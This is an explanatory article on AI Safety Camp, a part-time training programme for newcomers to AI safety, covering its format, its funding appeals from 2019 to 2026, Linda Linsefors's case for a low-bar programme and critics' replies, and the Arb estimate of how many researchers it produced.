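# Linda Linsefors's case for AI Safety Camp: its outcomes, its funding appeals and how they were judged

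## AI Safety Camp and its appeals for money

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a training programme for people who want to try working in AI safety, the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It mainly serves students and people early in their careers. Participants spend about three months on a single project in a small team and find out whether the work suits them. Linda Linsefors started the camp, which first ran in 2018, and organised several editions with Remmelt Ellen.

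By December 2023 the camp had run eight editions, with 74 teams and 251 participants, and had no money left to pay anyone to run it. Linsefors and Ellen made the shortfall public and asked for donations, arguing that the camp brings new researchers into AI safety for very little money. Some donors and grantmakers gave and others declined. Who was right depends largely on how many former participants would have entered the field without the camp, which is hard to establish. It also depends on which request is being judged, because the sums in the appeals range from $15,000 to $313,000 and would have funded quite different things.

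### Linsefors, Ellen and the two streams

Linsefors has a PhD in physics. She interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to make an AI system's aims match what people want. Later she joined Refine, a fellowship for alignment researchers. Besides the camp, she started AI Safety Support and the Virtual AI Safety Unconference. Ellen co-founded EA Netherlands, a Dutch effective altruism group, and ran its national conferences. When a critic called him the camp's founder, Ellen replied that he was "at best a co-founder" and that Linsefors deserved the credit for starting it.

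Ellen and Linsefors disagree about AI risk. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) safe, so he takes on only projects that aim to stop or restrict its development. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time, so she welcomes attempts to slow AI down and wants technical research as well. For the ninth edition, in early 2024, they split the camp into two streams so that each of them could accept projects without the other's agreement. Ellen ran "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI", the forerunner of the camp's current "stop/pause" projects, and Linsefors ran everything else.

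Linsefors's stream held most of the 29 projects that opened for applications that year. Its topics included agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). Ellen's stream had four projects: an engineering project on specifying what a model is for, journalism on misuses of generative AI, legal help for creative professionals, and a study of possible messages to Congress. The organisers turned away about a third of the proposals for Ellen's stream and a fifth of those for Linsefors's. Linsefors set a low bar on purpose because she doubts that anyone yet knows which approaches will work.

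### How an edition works

Each edition of the camp starts by looking for people with project ideas. *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the call for the 2024 edition, invited anyone with a project in mind and some research experience to apply as a research lead. Applicants write a project plan, and the organisers help them improve it where needed. Linsefors required a reasonable plan, a limited risk of doing harm, and a "theory of change", an account of how the project could reduce the risk from AI. She discussed the theory of change with every lead in her stream.

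Once the plans are ready, the organisers publish them and open applications for team members. Each lead writes questions specific to the project, interviews candidates and picks a team. Leads took on this role fairly recently. In earlier editions the organisers and their reviewers assessed the applicants. This took more time than any other part of running the camp, and the reviewers often could not tell, as a lead usually can, whether someone had the particular skills a project needed.

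Then the team works online and part-time for about three months. *AI Safety Camp 2024* schedules an opening weekend on 13 and 14 January for teammates to meet, research until late April, and four days of final presentations. Each team had a research lead, a team coordinator and other members. Teams met weekly and set the rest of their hours themselves, and some teams continued after the official end. A member of an earlier team recalled working about ten hours a week. Leads may mentor their teams but don't have to. They must work on the project themselves, which Linsefors says largely makes up for their having less experience than mentors in other programmes. The format has barely changed since. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, the call for the 2026 edition, describes the same steps but calls the research lead a "project lead".

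The camp's third edition took place in a Spanish hotel, and the fourth had to move online at short notice when COVID arrived. Ellen considers those two the weakest the camp has held. Moving online permanently removed the cost of venues and plane tickets. The main remaining costs are pay for the organisers and, when there is money for them, stipends for participants. In nearly every budget they have published, the organisers make a case about these two expenses.

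### Early grants and the FTX freeze

The camp's first grants were small. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, gave $25,000 in 2019. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) lists another $85,000 for a virtual and physical camp where applicants could test their fit for the research. Ellen recalls a further $35,000 in 2021 from a funder he abbreviates as SFP. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $130,000 for the second half of that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

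The camp's biggest grant came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *AI Safety Camp*, the camp's entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, it had received $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from EA Funds and $130,000 from SFF by July 2022. The Future Fund provided almost half of the $600,000 total.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes claw back money it gave away beforehand, so the organisers froze $255,000 in case they faced such a claim. In a short application early in 2023, they asked Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, to replace the FTX money, but it did not. In June they had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

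That was the ninth. The camp still had $99,000 of SFF money, but the organisers had earmarked it for participants' stipends and could not pay themselves.

### "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"

In December 2023, shortly before the camp's ninth edition, Linsefors and Ellen appealed for funding on Manifund, a website where projects ask the public for donations. Donors pledge money and get it back if the project misses its minimum by the deadline. Linsefors and Ellen gave sample budgets for an online camp and promised that if they raised an amount between two of these, they would run something in between.

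The "budget version" cost $58,000, which covered two organisers for four months at $7,000 each a month ($56,000) and $2,000 for software, with no stipends. The organisers would do the minimum needed to start the programme. Teams would get no continuous support once their projects began, and nobody would have time to evaluate the edition or improve the next one. The "normal version" cost $313,000, which covered three organisers for six months ($126,000), the same $2,000 for software, and $185,000 in stipends for a guessed 40 leads and 120 team members. (At the stated rates of $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per member, the stipends come to $180,000.) Stipends make up nearly three quarters of the difference between the two versions, so a donor who doubted that volunteers need paying could fund the normal version's staff and software for $128,000.

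The money came in slowly. On 24 January, Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the ninth edition was off to a good start, with 130 participants on 26 projects, but that they would not run a tenth without funding. They had used up their own savings. They thought the camp would probably end if they moved on to other jobs, because a programme is hard to restart once its organisers have gone. To show what donors would lose, they quoted a preliminary estimate of one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000 or so, from an impact study they had commissioned from Arb Research.

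By then, one private donor, Lucius Bushnaq, had given €5,000. Bushnaq was a former participant who worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Five more people had together pledged $7,000 on Manifund, but the camp needed another $21,000 to reach the $28,000 minimum, or the pledges would be returned. One reader asked whether former participants could fill the gap. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen had asked them and received some donations.

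At $7,000 a month each, $28,000 would have paid two people for two months, as another reader worked out. It was less than half the cost of the budget version, which was already the bare minimum. Ellen and Linsefors said that with this amount they might manage a minimal camp, in which they would spend two and a half months helping the research leads get started and leave the rest to them.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors wrote that she thought the organisers could run an edition for under $58,000 by streamlining it further, though quality would suffer somewhat. For her, the bigger problem was her own availability. If the camp paid her enough to live frugally for the rest of the year, she could come back and organise another edition, and would probably spend the remaining months on other AI safety work. Otherwise, she would need a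 different main income and could promise nothing. She did not know exactly how much pay would be enough.

Linsefors was also unsure whether anyone could replace her. The job requires both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and most people with both are busy. A newcomer would also need more hours at first than she and Ellen did after so many editions. If they raised only $28,000, they would try to run something roughly like another camp. "But in this case I'll probably quit after that," she wrote.

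The $28,000 threshold was the point at which existing pledges became secure, not the cost of a camp. Linsefors thought Ellen had chosen it hoping that money would also come from elsewhere, as about $5,500 already had. A donor who brought the total just past the threshold might have paid for one pared-down camp and then seen the organiser responsible for most of its projects leave. Linsefors deserves some credit for explaining this publicly while she was still asking for the money.

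### The tenth edition, and Linsefors steps down

Manifund's staff agreed to extend the deadline by two weeks, and the appeal ended well above its minimum. Donors on the site gave $65,500 for the tenth edition, slightly more than the budget version required. By the end of April 2024 the organisers had announced that the edition would go ahead. Ellen called even this a stretch, since neither organiser had been paid for running the ninth.

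*AI Safety Camp 10* received 405 applications for its 32 projects. Team applications closed in November 2024, and the camp ran from January to April 2025. Over the same year, other private donors gave $7,500. SFF made no main grant but gave $30,000 in "speculation grants", which it pays out before a funding round is complete. This brought the total to $103,000. In early December 2024, the organisers were still looking for money to pay stipends due the next month.

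They were soon fundraising again. The January 2025 appeal, by Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, set out what each level of funding would buy:

- At $15,000 there would be no full edition. Ellen and a newer organiser, the independent alignment researcher Robert Kralisch, would each support projects in their own field, ten in total.
- At $40,000 they would run an eleventh edition with 25 projects. An estimated $21,000 left over from earlier camps would bring their pay to $30,500 each.
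- At $70,000 they could hire a third organiser and host 35 projects.
- At $300,000 they could also pay stipends and host 40.

The $40,000 tier is lower than the $58,000 of a year earlier, but the surplus brings the organisers' pay to $61,000, slightly more than in the old budget version. The appeal eventually raised $45,115 from 24 donations, enough to run the edition but well short of the amount needed to fund the third organiser.

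Ellen wrote that Linsefors would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000, wondered whether this might be a vicious cycle in which organisers leave for lack of money and funders hold back for lack of organisers. Ellen asked Linsefors to reply, and she said she was leaving mainly because she was tired of organising and wanted to do other things. She explained that she stops feeling inspired by an event after running it a couple of times, and that carrying on past that point drains her. She called this "very normal behaviour for me" and said there was nothing wrong with the camp, which she still thought was great and would be sad to see end.

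Linsefors said money was not the main reason she left. A year earlier she had predicted that she would leave if the camp raised no more than $28,000, but the tenth edition raised more than twice that. Years of small budgets may still have made the work more tiring than it had to be. In the 2023 funding case, the two organisers said they were a little worn out from running operations and wanted a third person for that reason.

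### A matching grant and the twelfth edition

*AI Safety Camp 11* ran without her from January to April 2026, with team applications closing the previous November. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, more than Manifund donors had given in the two previous appeals combined.

Only $90,000 of the $200,000 was unconditional, including $20,000 that SFF had already awarded as a speculation grant. The other $110,000 was a matching pledge, under which SFF would add a dollar for each dollar the camp raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026, up to that limit.

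The next appeal relied on that match. In January 2026 Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, asked Manifund's donors for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 by 6 March. The match still had $90,000 unclaimed, so raising the full $90,000 would have brought in $180,000. Up to $126,000 would go on the basic costs of a twelfth edition, including organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Anything above that, up to $180,000, would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. They also wanted to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously when choosing leads.

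| Date | Source | Sum sought | Sum given or pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LTFF | – | $25,000 |
| May 2021 | LTFF | – | $85,000 |
| 2021 | SFP | – | $35,000 |
| Late 2021 | SFF | – | $130,000 |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | – | $290,000 (organisers later froze $255,000) |
| Dec 2023 appeal, 10th edition | Manifund donors | $28,000 minimum; budgets of $58,000 and $313,000 | $65,500 |
| 2024 | Other private donors | – | $7,500 |
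| 2024 | SFF speculation grants | – | $30,000 |
| Jan 2025 appeal, 11th edition | Manifund donors | $15,000 to $300,000 | $45,115 |
| 2025 | SFF | – | $90,000, plus up to $110,000 in matching funds |
| Jan 2026 appeal, 12th edition | Manifund donors | $20,000 minimum; $90,000 goal | $0 in late January; final result unclear |

In late January, with about six weeks to go, nobody had pledged anything on Manifund, but money was arriving by other routes. When the organisers repeated the appeal elsewhere, the unclaimed part of the match had fallen to $50,000, which suggests that outside donors had given about $60,000 towards it by then. It is unclear whether the Manifund appeal reached its minimum or whether a twelfth edition will take place. If that edition followed the schedule of the previous two, team applications would have closed in November 2026, but no call for them has surfaced.

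## Linsefors's argument for an open, low-cost programme

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied to the January 2024 appeal by asking whether anyone had written the case against the camp. He put the chance that funders had turned it down for some good reason above 30%, and he listed the reasons he could think of. Linsefors answered him the same day, 25 January, in several comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. She never laid her argument out in order, but it comes to roughly this:

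1. Many more people could contribute to AI safety than the selective programmes admit.
2. Those programmes reject some people who are worth training.
3. Less experienced leads can run useful projects if they write a plan and work in the team themselves.
4. Nobody knows which research direction will succeed, so the organisers should not choose among directions.
5. Participants are adults who can judge from a project's description whether it is worth their time.

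Together, these points support a large, cheap camp with a low bar for entry. Other people objected to each point, and some of Linsefors's replies are much stronger than others.

### The comparison with MATS

MATS is a selective, full-time programme that pairs trainees with established AI safety researchers. Kwa thought it had improved steadily for two years and now had more prestige than the camp. Strong candidates could also try Astra, another fellowship, or go straight into a residency at OpenAI or Anthropic. He concluded that the camp probably doesn't attract the best people.

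Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants are less talented on average, but wrote that this is by design, because a lower bar lets in people whom MATS misses. She would recommend MATS to anyone who can get in. But MATS draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people, which limits its size. She estimated that after MATS has made its selections, dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring are still left. Some good people also can't leave a job or a degree for a full-time programme.

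She gave no source for those numbers, but Ryan Kidd of MATS supported her main point. He was commenting on the Arb assessment, which Holton and Yagudin (2024) published as *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. Kidd wrote that MATS accepts about 15% of applicants and that many of the rest are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. Some already have experience in AI safety research. (Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb and former camp participant, remembered a rate nearer 3% for 2023, but Kidd is better placed to know.)

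Kidd's comment doesn't show whether MATS misjudges these people or just runs out of places. Linsefors cited participants who go on to MATS after the camp as evidence of misjudgement. This evidence is weaker than she suggested, because the camp may have improved them, or they may never have applied to MATS before.

Linsefors also argued that anyone who thinks a programme like MATS is the only kind worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selection is perfect, so that nobody worth accepting is ever rejected. She called the belief in perfect selection "kind of insane". She suspected that the belief about top talent was also wrong but didn't argue against it.

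Linsefors is right that selection is never perfect, so even someone who cares only about top talent should accept that MATS misses some of it. But that doesn't show the camp is worth running, because such a person could still prefer to spend the next dollar on more places at MATS, or expect the people it misses to reapply or find their own way into the field. Kwa had said that the best people go elsewhere, which Linsefors conceded. He hadn't said that MATS was the only programme worth running, and he later wrote that he might believe her on why the difference in talent was acceptable.

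### What it costs to reach the people MATS misses

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 edition, got less out of the camp than out of MATS but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed was about $50,000 for MATS, including stipends. Her figures make the camp about 17 to 83 times cheaper.

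Whether that is cheap enough depends on how many good people MATS misses, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people apply to MATS, 100 of them are exceptional, and MATS accepts 150 people, including 90 of the exceptional ones. It spends about $83,000 for each exceptional person it trains. The other ten are among the 850 rejected applicants. A camp that drew from these at random would need, on average, 85 places for each exceptional person it reached, which would cost $51,000 to $255,000.

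If MATS spotted only 70 of the 100, it would spend about $107,000 for each, while the camp would need about 28 places, at $17,000 to $85,000. So the camp's cheapest budget compares well in both cases, but the full budget with stipends does so only if MATS misses a lot of people. (This flatters the camp, since a MATS trainee gets far more training than a camp participant.)

Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, reached a similar view without calculating it. He thought that even someone 80% confident that only top talent matters should probably still want the camp, because it costs so little.

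Cutting stipends is the obvious way to save money. A year later, Remmelt Ellen repeated the appeal for funding in *We don't want to post again* (2025), and a reader, John Salter, suggested that stipends might take over 80% of the budget and bring less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they would take 76% of the budget in the fully funded version, and she more or less accepted his guess about the benefit. She said stipends came last in the camp's funding priorities because they were its least cost-effective part, though she thought those for people in low-income countries were probably worth paying. Salter also asked what participants would have been doing otherwise. Linsefors didn't answer that question, although her case depends on it much more than on stipends.

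Hundreds more people could perhaps contribute to AI safety research, but only if someone pays and supervises them. Kidd believes the field lacks mentors and research leads more than money. Holton and Yagudin note that if money is the bottleneck, producing more researchers won't advance the field. Ellen himself wrote in his appeal for the eleventh edition that the bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and managing organisations. He still argued for keeping a low-cost programme running, because institutions that come to recognise the risks may start hiring.

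### Someone MATS would turn away

A hypothetical software engineer in Warsaw has a full-time job and has finished an introductory course on AI safety, but she has never done research. MATS would want her full-time, and it asks applicants about research experience. She might not apply, and she would probably be rejected if she did.

The camp asks team members for at least five hours a week, and she can spare six. She applies to an interpretability project whose lead knows the theory but needs someone to build and debug the code. The lead interviews her and picks her over applicants who have read more about alignment but program badly. By late April she has worked about 90 hours. She may have research to show MATS, or she may have learnt that research bores her. One former participant found out at the camp that policy research was the wrong choice, and valued the camp for that.

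She might also have ended up in the same place without the camp, by volunteering on an open-source project that spring. In that case, the camp would have given her a pleasant few months but not changed the outcome.

Marcel Mir is a real example with some of the same features. He joined the ninth edition straight after a master's degree in technology law. His team worked on a technical way for developers to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to disclose what data they train on, and Mir checked that it fitted European law. The project grew into a submission to the EU's AI Office. When he wrote about it, Mir was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and he called the camp his gate into AI governance. His legal background would have been less obviously useful in a programme built around well-known technical mentors, although he doesn't say whether he applied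 to one.

### Leads nobody has heard of

Kwa also worried that a camp without the best participants would waste good mentors' time. Linsefors replied that the camp uses different people, who give their time in exchange for help with their own projects. She herself asked how a camp where inexperienced mentors lead inexperienced participants could go well. She answered that leads mainly propose and run a project rather than mentor, which she considers much easier than general mentorship, and that the written plan and their own work in the team help keep the project on course.

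For the 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp required leads to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, an earlier AI safety programme or a research internship. The 2025 call added a minimum time commitment for leads of ten hours a week.

Kidd gave a reason to doubt that this is enough. He wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few good mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. A project plan can't convey that knowledge. Linsefors wasn't sure that mentors were the main constraint, but said that if they were, that was a reason to give both programmes more money.

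But Kidd also supported part of her case. He thinks the field lacks people who can scope and lead a research project, and he reported that several MATS alumni credit the camp with helping them learn to do this. Tristan Williams, a lead in the ninth edition, thought he was probably too inexperienced to have led a project at SPAR, another part-time research programme, but the camp judged his application largely on the idea. Two of his team members then switched to focusing on AI safety, although Williams said he had no idea how much of this would have happened anyway.

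Lucius Bushnaq, the donor from Apollo Research, took part in 2022, when established mentors had proposed the projects. He looked quickly through the 2024 list and was surprised that the new projects seemed no worse on average. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a brief look by a grateful former participant. A better test would compare what teams produced under experienced and inexperienced leads, but nobody seems to have done one.

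### What gets a project accepted

Linsefors wanted a reasonable plan, a limited risk of harm, and a theory of change that works under reasonable and self-consistent assumptions. The theory of change was the only thing she said she filtered hard for. She wanted to know that the lead had thought about AI risk and about why the plan could make a difference.

Under its written criteria, AI Safety Camp also considered whether a remote team could finish the work in three months, and whether the lead had the skills, commitment and time to avoid letting the team down. It rejected any project that the organisers expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. The organisers judged the plan only after the applicant had revised it in response to their comments.

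This is a minimum standard, and projects that meet it don't compete with each other because the format has room for all of them. Linsefors defended this from her own experience of trying many ideas in AI safety, starting more projects than she finished and changing her mind often, which left her very unsure which perspective is correct. She also saw a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment, and believed that people will only find it if they can follow their own ideas.

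Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the LTFF, liked only a small fraction of the projects. This didn't surprise Linsefors, who predicted in the comments on the appeal for the eleventh edition that most people who read the list would find most of it unpromising but would disagree about which projects were good. Her prediction would be easy to check by asking five or six experienced researchers to rank the list separately. If the same projects ended up at the bottom each time, her case for not choosing between projects would be much weaker.

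Even if Linsefors is right about the disagreement, someone can be unsure which of ten projects is best and still be confident that two of them are hopeless. She must accept this to some degree, since she turned down a fifth of the proposals for her stream. She also defended her very low threshold on practical grounds, arguing that more people want to work on AI safety than there are openings, and that many of them learn more from even a mediocre project than from working alone.

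### Where Linsefors and Ellen disagree

Linsefors said the camp was strictest about harm, which is also the criterion where the two organisers' beliefs matter most. In January 2024 she said she was still trying to understand exactly why Ellen thinks nobody can make AGI safe, but that his reasons made little difference to the camp because she was happy to have his projects.

A year later she went further, saying she supported all of the stop/pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the website. She also agreed with Ellen that much of the AI safety community is too friendly with the leading AI companies.

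Ellen is more wary of Linsefors's side of the camp than she is of his. In the same discussion, he worried about projects that assume it is simple to make large AI systems safe. He argued that if former participants promote methods from these projects or sell them to companies, they may help those companies make dangerous systems look safe. He even said that some former participants having gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind was a reason not to donate.

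Barnett had the opposite worry. He thought all of Linsefors's projects were at least fine, but that three of the four in Ellen's stream were mostly advocacy and might make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed. He would have preferred research into the measures being advocated. Ellen replied that he had scoped each project carefully, and that he had approved a borderline one, about messages to Congress, on condition that its lead recruit people with experience in policy communication.

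So the organisers can apply the same rule about harm and reach different conclusions, and a project needs to satisfy only one organiser. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp tightened its requirements for stop/pause projects, asking their leads to have overseen work in the same area before or to have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had. This change addresses advocates' inexperience, but not the organisers' disagreement about what counts as harm.

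### Can newcomers judge for themselves?

If the organisers filter so lightly, participants may waste their time. Linsefors answered that "our participants are adults, and we treat them as such". The camp tells people what to expect, and every project plan must give them enough information to decide whether to join.

Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later returned to lead a project, thought this expected too much of people new to the field. He praised the camp warmly, but in 2025 he asked it to filter projects a bit more and to insist on a strong theory of impact for each one. He argued that participants would then learn to think about impact themselves, which he believes makes researchers much more valuable. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires a theory of impact that makes sense and treats it as one of the main criteria.

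Her reply shows that a filter exists, but Leong had asked for a *strong* theory. A theory can hold together under plausible assumptions and still be a poor bet, and a newcomer may not be able to tell. Barnett said his understanding of the problem when he joined the camp was "pretty dumb in hindsight". He also pointed out that newcomers might not know how unusual the views behind Ellen's stream are in AI safety, which a project description is unlikely to mention. In early 2026, AI Safety Camp moved some way towards Leong's position by announcing that it would examine research assumptions more rigorously, partly so that participants develop better research intuitions.

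Linsefors volunteered that at least one participant regretted joining and had said they could have learnt more by spending the time on other things. She took the complaint seriously, but she regularly met former participants who told her how useful the camp had been, which convinced her that it was clearly good overall. Her impression is probably too favourable, because disappointed participants are less likely to seek out the organiser afterwards. Still, the loss to any one person is fairly small, since five hours a week from mid-January to late April is about 75 hours. Linsefors added that with more staff the organisers could help leads improve weak projects, which would require money but not stricter selection.

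### The dispute over the pipeline

Kidd and Linsefors also disagreed about how to picture a career in AI safety. Kidd described a pipeline in which people begin as "unknown talent", become "informed talent" when they understand the scope of the problem, and become "empowered talent" when they can work on solutions and get hired or funded. Since many people attend several programmes, it is hard to divide the credit among the programmes. Kidd therefore proposed judging each programme by how well it does its own part, and giving more money to whichever stage is the bottleneck. He thought that both the camp and MATS should turn informed people into empowered ones, and that funders should judge them on their cost, speed and use of mentor time.

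Linsefors disliked this model and every other funnel she had seen. She thought it wasn't exactly wrong but left out so much that it often did more harm than good. People's actual paths, she argued, are less linear. For example, one of the previous year's research leads had joined a team in the current edition as a participant. In Kidd's model this looks like a step backwards, but Linsefors saw the person as lending their expertise to a project that could use it. She also objected that the model made the camp and MATS look interchangeable, or like better and worse versions of the same thing. She had no replacement and suspected that any equally tidy model would be just as bad.

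A commenter who posts as jacquesthibs described a path that fits both their views. He left his job and spent four months on a camp project, and he began spending time in the online community of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, because his mentors did. That led him to take an introductory AI safety course, which on Kidd's view should have come before the camp. Despite taking the course after the camp, he went on to attend MATS twice and receive funding for independent research.

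Linsefors is right about individual careers, but a funder can learn something from averages even when few people follow the standard route. Her best evidence that MATS misses good people is that some camp participants get in later, which is also an example of people moving from one stage to the next. She told Kidd that she didn't want programmes judged by their role in the pipeline, because she rejected the framework. That leaves a funder with no obvious way to choose between the camp and MATS. She preferred to ask people who had attended more than one programme how much each had mattered, and Arb was going to report their answers in a second study.

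## What the evidence on former participants shows

Many former participants in AI Safety Camp now work in AI safety, and quite a few say the camp led them to that work. But people apply because they already care about AI safety, so some would have found work in it anyway. The organisers have long lists of former participants' jobs and many testimonials, but only the Arb assessment tried to estimate how many researchers the field gained because of the camp.

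### Jobs, organisations and grants

In the January 2025 appeal, Ellen counted 43 jobs in AI safety, ten organisations that former participants had founded, and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. By then the camp had filled about 380 places over nine editions, and the organisers knew only some of what participants did afterwards.

The counts of jobs and organisations overlap. The itemised list has 29 positions marked as jobs and at least 16 founders, so the 43 jobs counted seem to include most of the founders. Ellen names Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab as organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. Linsefors started AI Safety Support herself, so it is weak evidence of what the camp does for other people.

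The list also includes a job at OpenAI. The organisers consider jobs there "net negative" and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build AGI, so by their own standards a few of these careers count against the camp.

The grants went to 11 projects, with a median of $30,000. A project on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000, and a project Ellen leads, which tries to formalise the claim that nobody can control AGI, received $305,000. Those two account for 65% of the money. More than half of the total came from SFF, which also funds the camp, so the projects drew largely on money already set aside for causes like AI safety.

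### What former participants credit to the camp

Lucius Bushnaq wrote in a comment on Ellen's appeal that without the 2022 edition he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and possibly never. The project he began there continued for two years, first on LTFF grants and then at Apollo Research. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became AI Standards Lab, also guessed that he would have started at least a year later. He thought some EU standards then close to completion would have been much weaker without the project. JJ Hepburn, who took part in the third edition and helped organise the fourth, said the camp had probably brought forward his full-time work by at least 18 months.

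These comments are more useful than general praise because they estimate what would have happened otherwise. They mostly describe people entering the field sooner, which is worth less than a whole career but could still justify the camp's cost. Arb estimated that supporting a researcher through the LTFF costs about $80,000 a year. On the generous assumption that a newcomer's year of work is worth that much, a camp costing $3,000 per participant would pay for itself if one participant in 27 started a year earlier.

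Nobody can estimate that share from comments on a fundraising page, especially when two of these three people, Bushnaq and Gil, were donors.

Gavin Leech, who took part in 2018, suggested in a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment that the camp had helped him by giving him a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and less uncertainty about whether he should try. He guessed that about a quarter of his cohort needed this, and that it works 20 times better in person. If he is right, the camp lost much of this benefit when it moved online.

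Two other sources of evidence are independent of the organisers. In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, surveyed people about resources for learning about alignment. Ninety-nine people rated the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). The camp had the highest average rating, 3.4, and people paid to do technical alignment research gave it an average of 3.7. But when those professionals rated what they would recommend to newcomers, the camp came fifth, behind an introductory course, a series of videos, a book and a podcast.

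The comparison favors the camp because its raters had chosen to spend months on a project, while someone rating a podcast might have tried one episode. Filan warned that a high score from a few users doesn't show that other people would find a resource useful. He didn't ask anyone what they would have done without the camp.

Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He had expected the camp's value to lie mainly in signalling, or helping people show employers what they can do. After the interviews, he attributed 35% of the value to testing whether the work suits someone, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research itself. Mentors mattered surprisingly little, since most couldn't spare much time. Ellen replied that these weights matched his impressions of the first five editions, though he thought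 the contacts people made had also mattered a lot for some careers.

Steiner also found that participants had typically been thinking about alignment for a year or more before they arrived. He liked the camp and recommended it broadly, but said he couldn't easily separate its effect from what participants would have done anyway. Signalling makes the camp's effect even harder to judge. If an organisation has one opening and a camp project helps one candidate beat another, the camp has changed who gets the job without adding a researcher to the field.

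### How Arb counted new researchers

Holton and Yagudin borrowed a model from growth economics, in which a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well they are matched to projects. They reasoned that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and that a short camp can't affect the other factors much in the long term. So they tried to estimate the conversion rate, the share of participants who become AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

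They surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four people called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment work, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17%, but people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so Holton thought this was too high. If the camp converted nobody except those four, the rate across all 249 participants would be 1.6%. (Elsewhere in the assessment the four become five, which would make it 2%. One of them is Leech.)

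To avoid relying on who chose to reply, Arb also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. After Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, eight remained, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that this share would be 5–10% in future editions.

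Holton and Yagudin named Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research, as a typical example of the eight. They thought Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, had had the most impact.

Removing experienced researchers makes the estimate more cautious, but it doesn't show that the other eight needed the camp. Someone who applies to one research programme is probably looking for other ways into the field too. But a search for publications misses people who go into policy or engineering, or who run organisations. The best check would be to follow applicants the camp narrowly rejected and see how many publish anyway. If 5% of them did, the camp would account for only about 2.9 percentage points of the 7.9%.

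The sample is also small. Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, eight people out of 101 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the true rate. That is wider than Holton's range, and it accounts only for sampling error, not for doubts about whether the camp caused the change.

### What each new researcher costs

To estimate the cost per new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of roughly $60,000 and $300,000. The camp would produce five new researchers a year at a rate of 5%, and ten at 10%.

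| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers quoted only the middle two figures, $12,000 to $30,000. They took this range from Arb's summary, and it omits both the best and worst cases, so it isn't obviously slanted. But it combines the cheap camp at the low rate with the expensive camp at the high rate. A donor should have expected to pay $6,000 to $12,000 per researcher for the cheap camp, or $30,000 to $60,000 for the full version with stipends.

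The cost per new researcher can also be estimated from money the camp actually had. Its ninth edition had 130 participants and $99,000 for stipends. If 5–10% of the participants became new researchers, there would be between 6.5 and 13 of them, at about $8,000 to $15,000 each. But Linsefors and Ellen worked unpaid. If their time was worth the $56,000 they budgeted for two organisers the following year, the total rises to $155,000 and the cost to about $12,000 to $24,000 each. These calculations are not Arb's or the organisers'.

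The wider interval of 4–15% gives a cost of roughly $8,000 to $29,000. At 1.6%, the cost would be about $74,000, still slightly less than a year's support for one researcher through the LTFF. The camp therefore looks cheap unless almost none of the conversions are real.

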